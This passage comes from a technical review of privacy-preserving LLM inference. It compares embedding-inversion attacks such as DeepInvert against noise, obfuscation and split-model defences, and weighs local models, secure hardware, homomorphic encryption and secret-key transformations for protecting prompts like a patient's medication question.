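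Against noise-based defences, DeepInvert first rescales the vectors and uses principal components to remove some of the noise. Rescaling accounted for most of the gain. Against DPNR at ε = 15, rescaling raised recovery from 60.5% to 86.6%, and removing noise added only 0.3 points.

For BERT and RoBERTa, training took 2 to 5 hours on one H800, a data-centre graphics card, or 7 to 10 hours with seven shadow models. For Llama 3 8B and Qwen3.5-27B, it took 24 to 48 hours on four cards, or 96 to 192 GPU hours. Any company that runs such models can afford this. Since every ObfusLM client has its own secret, an attacker would probably have to repeat at least part of the training for each client.

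### Nine defences on film reviews

The table shows token recovery from film reviews when RoBERTa's first three layers run on the client. Without a defence, the model classified 95.4% of reviews correctly. Two of the defences have not been described yet. SentinelLMs shuffles the vocabulary and applies a geometric transformation to the embeddings, and Datamix mixes several inputs.

| Defence | ε | Task accuracy | Nearest neighbour | InvBert | DeepInvert |
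|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SentinelLMs | none | 94.7% | 87.2% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Datamix | none | 90.0% | 1.4% | 81.9% | 93.8% |
| SanText | 3 | 84.6% | 56.6% | 76.2% | 84.4% |
| CusText | 3 | 93.0% | 81.1% | 94.3% | 94.3% |
| TextObfuscator | 3 | 90.7% | 0% | 79.3% | 91.6% |
| ObfusLM | 3 | 89.8% | 19.5% | 72.4% | 82.7% |
| ObfusLM | 0.1 | 86.4% | 17.5% | 26.2% | 73.5% |
| DPNR | 10 | not given | not given | 63.5% | 77.3% |
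| CAPE (2021) | low | maintained | not given | not given | limited |
| DP-Forward | low | maintained | not given | not given | limited |

*DeepInvert* presents the results for CAPE (2021) and DP-Forward in a chart, so the table describes them in words. The ε values don't measure the same thing in every row.

The nearest-neighbour attack recovered nothing from TextObfuscator, while DeepInvert recovered 92%. DeepInvert's largest advantage over InvBert was against ObfusLM at ε = 0.1, the setting ObfusLM's developers recommend. Its advantage was small against CusText, where most of the recovered tokens were probably words the defence had left unchanged. The nearest-neighbour attack's score of 81% roughly indicates how many words were unchanged.

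CAPE (2021) and DP-Forward are exceptions to the general pattern. At low ε, they limited recovery and still let the model classify reviews. This may be because classifying a review takes only one yes-or-no decision, so the model can combine weak evidence from many noisy vectors, whereas an attacker has to identify each token separately. When the task was finding names in news text, however, both methods reduced the model's F1 to zero.

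The exception also depends on what the guarantee covers. If ε = 1 covers the whole text, the 73% limit on evenly balanced yes-or-no questions applies here too. A method that scores well above 73% on such questions at ε = 1 must have a narrower guarantee, such as one for single tokens. DeepInvert is unreliable under very strong noise because the teacher's predictions are then too poor to learn from. Its low recovery rates there are weaker evidence of privacy than a correct formal guarantee.

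### What the attacker had

DeepInvert's attacker knows the model's architecture and can simulate the defence, but doesn't know the client's secrets. In the main tests, the attacker also had text from the same source as the private text, and its unlabelled vectors included the ones it was trying to decode. The table shows how much the unlabelled vectors helped against ObfusLM at ε = 0.1.

| Unlabelled reviews available | Tokens recovered |
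|---|---|
| None | 34.4% |
| 50 other reviews | 40.2% |
| 1,821 other reviews | 54.5% |
| The same 1,821, plus the 872 under attack | 73.5% |

The held-out result, 54.5%, applies to a server that decodes new prompts with an attack it has already trained. The 73.5% applies to a server that stores prompts and trains on them later. Both are realistic, since an honest-but-curious server receives the vectors and may keep them.

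When the attacker's own text came from Wikipedia instead of film reviews, recovery fell from 73.5% to 47.1% for ObfusLM, and from 77.3% to 71.6% for DPNR at ε = 10. InvBert recovered only 18.4% from ObfusLM in this test. The study leaves out gradients, so it does not measure the additional leak during training.

### Repairing the reconstruction with a language model

A language model can often correct mistakes in a rough reconstruction. *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (2026) describes TokenInv, a 2025 attack that builds this correction into its search. TokenInv first looks for embeddings that would produce the received hidden states. To turn those embeddings into text, it considers ten nearby tokens and ten that another language model suggests from context, and uses the hidden states to help choose among them.

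An attacker can also give the altered text directly to a language model, as Meisenbacher and colleagues did with three example pairs. In *Reconstruction of Differentially Private Text Sanitization via Large Language Models*, Pang, Lu and colleagues (2024) supplied pairs of original and privatised text, either as examples in the prompt or as training data, and found that models from several companies could recover private content. But the targets were texts the models had already been trained on, so the models may have recalled some of the content, which they couldn't do with a new medical question.

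Repair can produce fluent text with the wrong details. In one of DeepInvert's examples, the original described a patient with major depressive disorder who took fluoxetine and had a blood pressure of 152/94. The attack recovered the drug but changed the diagnosis to "minor depressive disorder" and the blood pressure to 155/95. Both mistakes are plausible, so a language model would probably not correct them. Testers should score the text before and after repair, and count invented details as errors.

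### Measuring utility at the same setting

A low recovery rate is useful only if the model still works at the same setting. The table shows DeepInvert's results on medical exam questions. Answer overlap is a ROUGE-1 score, where 1 means the answer contains the same words as the reference.

| Model | Defence | Answer overlap | Tokens recovered | Sensitive tokens recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | None | 0.804 | 99.9% | 99.9% |
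| Llama 3 8B | DPNR, ε = 15 | 0.725 | 95.3% | 95.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | SanText, ε = 3 | 0.539 | 71.1% | 69.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | ObfusLM, ε = 1 | 0.471 | 80.4% | 76.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | DP-Forward, ε = 15 | 0.023 | 8.4% | 15.1% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | None | 0.960 | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | DPNR, ε = 15 | 0.043 | 33.1% | 37.4% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | ObfusLM, ε = 1 | 0.353 | 85.2% | 83.9% |

With Llama 3, DPNR left the answers usable but exposed 95% of the prompt. DP-Forward exposed only 8% but made the answers useless. That 8% may be no better than guessing, but *DeepInvert* doesn't report how much an attacker could guess without the protected input. None of the defences in the table combined good answers with low recovery.

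DPNR's results also show why a test has to use the model that clients will use. Llama 3 and Qwen received the same noise, but the numbers in Llama 3's hidden states were about 6.5 times as large as the noise, compared with 1.5 times for Qwen. The same ε therefore left almost everything readable in Llama 3 and ruined Qwen's answers.

A single utility score can miss serious damage to a model's performance. In one split-training system that Politis and Pappas reviewed, the loss on unseen text rose by only 0.034, within the permitted limit, but the share of answer tokens the model predicted correctly fell from 34.8% to 18.2%.

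### How the measure changes the verdict

Dong and colleagues distinguish three goals an attacker may have: recovering the exact tokens, recovering the meaning, or inferring a fact about the person. Take two invented reconstructions of Maria Keller's question:

> I'm Laura Becker, 34, and I take vitamins. Can I take zinc for my skin?

> Maria Keller is 67 and on warfarin. Is ibuprofen safe for her knee?

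| Measure | Laura Becker version | Maria Keller version |
|---|---|---|
| Correct word at the correct position | 9 of 15 | 2 of 15 |
| Word overlap (ROUGE-L) | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Sensitive words recovered anywhere | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Meaning preserved | No | Yes |
| Whole text recovered exactly | No | No |

By the first two measures, the harmless reconstruction looks like the worse leak.

Different measures can also give conflicting results for real defences. Politis and Pappas (2026), in *What Gradients Add to Text Leakage in Split Language Models*, tested secret mixup, which blends each vector with a decoy during training. Their attacks recovered at most 1.5% of 32-token passages without error, so secret mixup looks excellent if only exact copies count. But the attacks recovered 83% to 91% of tokens, 48% to 66% of names and 94% to 97% of numbers. Such an attack would probably reveal Maria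 Keller's age, and quite possibly her name.

Exact matching can also count trivial errors as failures. With no defence and no gradients, the attack got the first token wrong in 2,408 of 5,120 passages. In about a third of these cases, the only mistake was a space before the word, which is invisible in print.

InvBert's results against ObfusLM on medical questions also varied widely by measure. With Llama 3, InvBert recovered 46% of tokens and 35% of sensitive tokens, but scored only 15 out of 100 on BLEU, which rewards longer runs of matching words. *DeepInvert* concludes that sensitive tokens are about as exposed as others, which fits the results of its own attack better than those of InvBert.

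The share of sensitive items recovered, including paraphrases, is probably the most informative single measure for a private prompt. This measure depends on who decides what is sensitive. The DeepInvert evaluation used GPT-5.6 to label names, drugs, diagnoses and measurements, and someone should check such labels by hand. Token recovery is still useful for comparing attacks, and whole-text recovery shows whether an attacker gets a perfect copy.

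An average recovery rate can hide the worst cases. In one set of tests, Politis and Pappas found an average rate of 3.7% over three sessions, but 5.7% in one of them. A tester should report the recovery rates for the most exposed prompts as well as the average.

### Wrong labels and uncalibrated attacks

In November 2026, Politis and Pappas reanalysed their own privacy tests, most of which concerned training. They gave each claim one of five verdicts: a breach, no leak detected, undetermined, an invalid measurement, or a conclusion outside the scope of the test. The conclusion that the training system with the zero gradients had passed was outside the scope, because the test had covered only one of the two channels.

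One of the invalid measurements came from a test that labelled each hidden state with the next token instead of the current one. In "I take warfarin", it would have scored the attack on whether it could recover "warfarin" from the vector for "take". The attack could then score low just because the next word was hard to predict, even if it could recover every current word perfectly. The same mistake could easily occur in a test of inference.

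Another set of experiments tested 19 defence configurations and required 24 attacks. Only four of the attacks had detected a known leak in an earlier check. Those four found leaks in 13 configurations, and these findings stand even though the other 20 attacks were unreliable. The privacy of the remaining six configurations was undetermined, because attacks that don't work can't show that a defence is safe.

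Another claim wrongly equated protection against a network eavesdropper with protection against the server. The client multiplied its hidden states by a secret matrix, and an eavesdropper without the matrix recovered few tokens. But the server held the same matrix so that it could undo the multiplication, so anyone who controlled the server could undo it too. This problem applies to inference as much as to training.

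### Why a failed attack proves no bound

Let R be the recovery rate of the attack that a tester tried, and R* the rate of the best possible attack with the same information. Then

R ≤ R*

A successful attack proves that R* is at least R, but a failed one leaves R* unknown. For example, InvBert recovered 26.2% of tokens from ObfusLM, but DeepInvert later recovered 73.5%. Low estimates of mutual information from a trained critic have the same weakness.

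Politis and Pappas also give a simple proof that a server that sees everything an eavesdropper sees can attack at least as well, given the same computing budget. The server can run the eavesdropper's best attack and ignore its extra information. An eavesdropper's failure doesn't show that the server would fail too.

For word replacement, a tester can sometimes calculate R* directly. If the attacker ignores context, the best strategy that Tong and colleagues derive has an expected success rate of

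R* = Σ_y maxₓ Pr(x) · Pr(y | x)

where x is an original word and y is its replacement. Suppose 80% of users who ask a question take warfarin and 20% take apixaban. The client keeps the true drug with probability 0.7 and swaps it for the other with probability 0.3. If the server receives "warfarin", the best guess is warfarin, which contributes 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. If it receives "apixaban", the best guess is still warfarin, because 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 is more than 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14. The total is 0.80, the same as guessing warfarin without looking at the message.

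This calculation is exact only if the word probabilities are right and the attacker can't use the surrounding words. If the attacker can use them, there are too many possible sentences for an exact calculation to be practical. Tong and colleagues then rely on a trained model's estimates, so an attacker with a better model could exceed their figure. A correct differential privacy guarantee holds however good the attacker's model is, although its limit is often too loose to be useful. For adversarially trained encoders and for fusion without calibrated noise, the only evidence of privacy is their performance against the attacks tried so far.

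## Choosing and deploying a method

No method in the tests above protects a whole prompt in every setting, so the choice depends on the service and the task. Six questions narrow it down:

1. **What does the service accept?** If it accepts only text, the client can change, remove or hide words but can't send altered vectors.
2. **Who is the observer?** TLS already stops a network eavesdropper. If the observer is the vendor, assume that it knows the method and has similar text to train on.
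3. **Will the provider retrain its model?** TextObfuscator, TextMixer, PPFT and DEL all need a server model trained on altered input. A vendor with one model for all its customers is unlikely to provide that.
4. **Which words or attributes matter?** The client can simply delete a name that the answer doesn't depend on. A drug that determines the answer needs a different approach.
5. **Is the task classification or generation?** Strong noise can leave enough information for a simple label. In DeepInvert's tests on medical questions, no defence combined good written answers with low recovery.
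6. **How many turns will there be?** Fresh randomisation adds to the total ε with every message, while fixed replacements let the server count repeated words.

### What chat services accept

Commercial chat services generally don't accept the inputs that three of the four families need. OpenAI's *Create a model response* describes an endpoint that takes text or images, and OpenAI's *websocket events* also lists files. Anthropic's *Create a Message* describes messages that contain text, images or both. None of these formats carries token embeddings or hidden states, so the client can't use noise on vectors, adversarially trained encoders or representation fusion. It can still replace words, paraphrase, send decoys or remove details.

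An organisation that runs its own server has more choice. In vLLM's chat interface, a message can combine ordinary text with embeddings, so a hospital could send its instructions as text and only the patient's question as vectors. Operators have good reason not to accept embeddings from strangers, because a payload of a few hundred bytes can expand to hundreds of gigabytes in memory, according to vLLM's security documentation. The software therefore limits the expanded size to 2 GiB by default.

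### The warfarin question on a text-only API

Maria Keller's device can remove her name and replace "67" with "over 65" without affecting the answer much. The vendor then sees that someone over 65 takes warfarin. It may still be able to identify her because she is logged in to her own account. If a pharmacy's app sent the question through the pharmacy's account, the vendor could not identify her that way.

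A program on the device has to find the sensitive details first. In *Demystifying the Privacy-Utility Trade-off in LLM Interactions*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model, Veilmind-4B, to find sensitive statements, keep, remove or replace each one, and restore the personal context when the reply arrives. It found 72.7% of sensitive statements, up from 52.4% before training, but still missed more than a quarter. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the larger model that generated its training examples, found 77.4%.

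The same study, from September 2026, tested when removing or replacing details is worthwhile, using 384 prompts with five sensitive statements each. Liu and colleagues removed one statement at a time, sent the result to Gemini 2.5 Flash, and had a reward model (a model trained to rate answers) score the reply. The table shows how the average score changed.

| Task | Detail removed | Change in score |
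|---|---|---|
| Carrying out a task | Social relationships | −14.25 |
| Personal conversation | Health | −5.78 |
| Personal conversation | Social relationships | −2.07 |
| Analysis and reasoning | Health | +0.12 |
| Carrying out a task | Health | +0.19 |
| Looking up information | Finances | +0.56 |

A fixed rule such as "always remove health details" would therefore cost almost nothing in some tasks and a lot in others.

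Replacing a detail with an invented one can be worse than removing it. When the model had to carry out a task, removing health details scored 14.04 points higher than replacing them, because replacement led the model to base its answer on a false illness. Replacement scored 1.64 points higher than removal for health details in personal conversations, where the model could still respond sympathetically, and 1.33 points higher for financial details in problem solving, where the model could still show the right calculation with an invented figure.

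Details also interact. Liu and colleagues compared the effect of removing two statements, A and B, with the sum of their separate effects:

I = ΔR(A, B) − [ΔR(A) + ΔR(B)]

Here ΔR is the change in score. A negative I means that removing both details lowers the score more than removing each separately would suggest. This happened with health details and personal interests or opinions (I = −6.05), perhaps because an illness often explains why someone wants to change a habit. A positive I suggests that the details overlap. For example, "student" implies "studies", so removing only one of them protects little.

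These averages are a rough guide. With six types of task and seven types of detail, some combinations must include few prompts, especially for pairs. One pair had an interaction score of +47.8, which is hard to interpret as a typical effect. The reward model also rated general quality and didn't check medical facts. An average gain from removing health details is weak evidence about Maria Keller's question, where the health detail determines the answer.

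Replacing "warfarin" could produce dangerous advice, and deleting it would leave the model to guess. A better option is to ask a more general question:

> Which medicines are dangerous to combine with ibuprofen for someone over 65?

A good answer would list blood thinners, and Maria Keller or a program on her device could check the list for warfarin. The vendor would learn only that someone over 65 is asking about ibuprofen. This approach works when one reply can cover all the likely private values, but not for a long case history, where the answer depends on a combination of details.

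### The same question in an organisation's own split deployment

Suppose a hospital runs an open-weight model on rented graphics cards and wants to hide prompts from the cloud company. It keeps the embedding step and the first and last few layers on its own machines. The hospital controls the whole model, so it can send vectors rather than text and retrain any part.

Vectors take up far more space than text. A 100-token prompt with 4,096 dimensions and two bytes per number needs

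100 × 4,096 × 2 = 819,200 bytes

or about 0.8 MB. The same prompt as text takes a few hundred bytes. On a connection that uploads 10 megabits per second, the vectors take about 0.7 seconds. Encoding them as text for a web request, as vLLM requires for prompt embeddings, adds a third and brings the total to 1.1 MB. Maria Keller's question, at perhaps 25 tokens, would grow from 76 bytes to about 200 KB.

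In a three-part split, generating each token also transfers about 8 KB in each direction, so a 200-token answer adds 1.6 MB each way. DEL's compression would shrink the 100-token prompt to about 6.4 KB.

During generation, network delay matters more than the volume of data. Cunningham tried to reduce the number of round trips with lookahead decoding, which guesses several tokens and checks them together. On a link with a 78-millisecond round trip, this raised the speed of Mistral 7B from 8.3 to at most 9.3 tokens a second. Choosing a closer data centre would help more, since Cunningham's model of the delays predicts 15.9 tokens a second on a 20-millisecond link, even without lookahead.

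Splitting the model doesn't by itself hide the prompt. A simple classifier trained on about 880 tokens recovered 59% of tokens when two layers ran locally and 35% when eight did. These results varied by about 10 points between runs. The cloud company could also download the public model and use the much stronger position-by-position attacks. Noise strong enough to stop those attacks would probably ruin written answers. If the hospital only wanted to sort questions into "urgent" and "routine", training the model on noisy vectors might be worth testing.

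For written answers, the hospital should consider running a smaller model itself, using secure hardware or encryption, or transforming the model with a secret key.

### Running a smaller model locally

A local model sends nothing to a server, so the user has to trust only the device and its software. The main drawback is that the model is less capable. On Cunningham's 24 GB graphics card, Mistral 7B ran alone at about 39 tokens a second, several times faster than when it was split.

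It makes sense to test a local model alone before trying any complicated protection, because the InferDPT comparisons showed that it can do as well without a privatised remote reply as with one. But a small model may not be reliable enough for medical questions, so the hospital should check its answers on cases with known solutions.

### Secure hardware

SpliTEE combines an enclave on an ordinary processor with an unprotected graphics card, but newer graphics cards can be inside the protected area. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, tested such a system for Confidential.ai, a confidential-computing company. Its Intel processor encrypts a virtual machine's memory with keys that the host's operator never has, and NVIDIA's confidential mode extends the protection to the graphics cards and the links between them.

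Before sending a prompt, the client checks an attestation, a signed record of the software loaded when the machine started. That software still reads the prompt as plain text, so the user has to trust the chip makers and know that the software doesn't log or forward prompts. *Privacy from Symmetry* warns that hardware flaws, timing and resource use can also reveal sensitive details.

On NVIDIA B200 cards, the protection reduced throughput by 1% to 3% when Asad and Grunseid configured the software well, and by 30% to 40% with standard settings. Most of the avoidable slowdown came from sending commands to the card one at a time, because encryption added about 12 microseconds to each. In a synthetic test with 181 commands per generated token, each step took 2.41 times as long with protection as without it. Bundling the commands reduced this to 1.04 times. Asad and Grunseid measured only performance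 and assumed the protection was secure.

Andreoletti and colleagues, two of whom work for the private-AI company Prem AI, recommend secure hardware for large-scale use today and see fully homomorphic encryption as the long-term goal.

### Cryptographic inference

Fully homomorphic encryption lets the server compute on encrypted numbers without decrypting them. The client embeds and encrypts the prompt, and only the client has the key that can decrypt the result. The usual scheme for language models, CKKS, supports additions, multiplications and rotations of encrypted lists, so developers approximate functions such as softmax with polynomials. A ciphertext can go through only a limited number of multiplications before the server has to refresh it, which takes a lot of computation.

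*An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) took 366.4 seconds to process a 128-token input on one H100, a data-centre graphics card. The more recent *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) processed a 128-token prompt with the same model in 94.5 seconds on one H100 and 25.3 seconds on eight. The TurboFHE times cover only the prompt, and the server still has to compute every token of the answer.

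The user has to trust the encryption scheme and keep the key secret. Fan and colleagues treat the prompt's length and the running time as public. They also assume the server follows the protocol, since encryption alone doesn't prove the returned result is correct.

Another approach, secure multi-party computation, divides the work between parties that exchange masked data. It requires a lot of communication, and some versions assume that the servers don't collude.

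### Secret-key transformations

Two methods from 2026 change both the input and the model's weights so that the changes cancel out during inference. They preserve accuracy much better than random noise does, but their protection depends on a secret key.

*Privacy from Symmetry* introduces ConjFormer, which rotates the embeddings. The client chooses secret rotation matrices U and O. It replaces a layer's weight matrix W with

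Ŵ = OWUᵀ

and uploads the result. During inference it sends XUᵀ instead of the embeddings X, and the server computes

XUᵀŴᵀ = XUᵀUWᵀOᵀ = XWᵀOᵀ

because UᵀU is the identity matrix. This is the correct output, XWᵀ, in rotated form. The client reverses the final rotation and chooses the next token locally, so the server doesn't receive the answer as text. The normalisation step needs a small change so that it works on rotated vectors.

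In tests on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B, ConjFormer increased perplexity by 0.4%. An attacker allowed ten guesses per token recovered at most 1.3% of tokens, compared with more than 35% without rotation. But rotation preserves vector lengths and distances, and the server can also see repeated tokens and attention scores. The method has no formal privacy guarantee, and a leaked key exposes every session that used it.

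*Towards Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference via Covariant Obfuscation* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), from ByteDance and Nanjing University, presents AloePri, which works with much larger models. As in ObfusLM, the client secretly renumbers the vocabulary. It also adds noise to the weights, multiplies them by secret matrices and uploads the altered model. The client and server then exchange renumbered tokens. AloePri works with standard serving software and adds almost no network traffic.

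For DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, which has 671 billion parameters, preparation took about 8 hours. Accuracy fell by at most 3.5%, and the average time per output token rose from 19.1 to 19.6 milliseconds. The client needs access to the weights, and the server needs a separate altered copy of the model for each key. This setup may suit a hospital group but would be very expensive for individual users.

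An attack that matched the altered weights to the public ones recovered 4.8% of tokens from the DeepSeek model but 25% from Qwen3 14B. It recovered less than 3% of personal identifiers from every model tested. The tests didn't include DeepInvert, an attack that was effective against ObfusLM.

AloePri's formal guarantee can be very weak. If the client doesn't also randomise its tokens, the privacy budget for two prompts that differ by one swap in the numbering is (n − 1)ε₂, where n is the vocabulary size and ε₂ depends on the noise in the weights. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, even an ε₂ of 0.01 gives a budget of about 1,500.

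*When Shuffling Fails* (November 2026) describes an attack on KV-Cloak, which protects a model's stored attention data with secret matrices and shuffling. KV-Cloak's developers argued that there were too many possible orders to search, but repeated tokens make many of those orders identical, and the remaining differences can expose secret matrices that the client reuses. The attack doesn't directly break AloePri or ConjFormer, but it shows that a large number of possible keys doesn't guarantee security.

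| Alternative | What the user has to trust | What the operator can still see |
|---|---|---|
| Removing details locally | The program that finds them | The rest of the prompt and the answer |
| Smaller local model | The device and its software | Nothing |
| Secure hardware | The chip makers and the attested software | Message sizes and timing |
| Homomorphic encryption | The encryption scheme and the client's key | Prompt length and running time |
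| Secret-key transformation | The key and the transformation's resistance to attack | Altered tokens or vectors, including repetitions |

If a local model isn't good enough, secure hardware looks like the best choice for the hospital because it slows the model only slightly and doesn't distort the question. A secret-key transformation could be useful on older graphics cards that lack this protection, but the hospital should first test it against attacks trained on text like its own.

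### Evidence of real deployments

At least one company sells input privatisation. Protopia AI's Stained Glass Transform uses a proxy that turns messages into altered embeddings and forwards them to a server the customer chooses. AWS Marketplace's *Stained Glass Transform for Nemotron-3-Super-120B* lists a version for one open-weight model at $250,000 a year per running copy of the proxy. Protopia updated it in September 2026. The listing has no customer reviews, and Amazon doesn't vouch for the vendor's description.

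Protopia says on HPE's *Protopia AI* page that its product eliminates the risk of exposing plain text on shared infrastructure. Wand AI, which has announced a partnership with Protopia, says government agencies could share a system without plain text leaving their trust boundary. These marketing claims aren't evidence of how many customers use the product or how well it resists attack.

Protopia's code wasn't public, so Lin and colleagues tested their own version of the method on Qwen2.5 14B. Nearest-neighbour matching recovered 11% of tokens, but InvBert, a trained attack, recovered 99%. Accuracy on a general knowledge test fell from 82% to 30%. The commercial product may perform much better than this reconstruction, so a buyer should ask to run a trained attack on the product itself.

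NVIDIA describes prompt embeddings as a "secure alternative" to text prompts, but its full code example sends them unaltered, so a nearest-neighbour attack would recover the text. NVIDIA's design does include a proxy that could apply a privacy transformation first.

ByteDance's team reports integrating AloePri into an industrial system to evaluate it, which doesn't show that customers regularly use it. Secure hardware is easier to buy. For example, Google Cloud offers confidential computing on machines with GPUs and has released open-source tools for encrypting prompts and responses.

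### Signs of a bad deployment

- **The stated ε has no unit.** An ε of 3 means little unless the vendor says whether it covers a token, a message or a whole conversation.
- **The only attack is nearest-neighbour matching.** In Lin and colleagues' tests, this attack recovered 38% of tokens from DP-Forward, while InvBert recovered 77%.
- **Utility and privacy come from different settings.** Veilmind-4B's utility score of 86.8% comes from a mode that favours good answers. Its leakage rate of 40.5% comes from a mode that favours privacy. The untrained version shows why these numbers don't belong together: its utility was 75.5% in the first mode but only 65.5% in the second.
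- **The evidence is for a different task.** DP-Forward classified 93.6% of film reviews correctly in the same tests, but Lin and colleagues couldn't use it to generate text.
- **The tests cover only single messages.** Liu and colleagues, for example, leave conversations with several turns to future work. A user who plans to ask follow-up questions needs to know whether replacements or keys stay the same, and what the server can learn from all the messages together.
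- **The answer returns as readable text.** The reply can then reveal what the client hid in the prompt.
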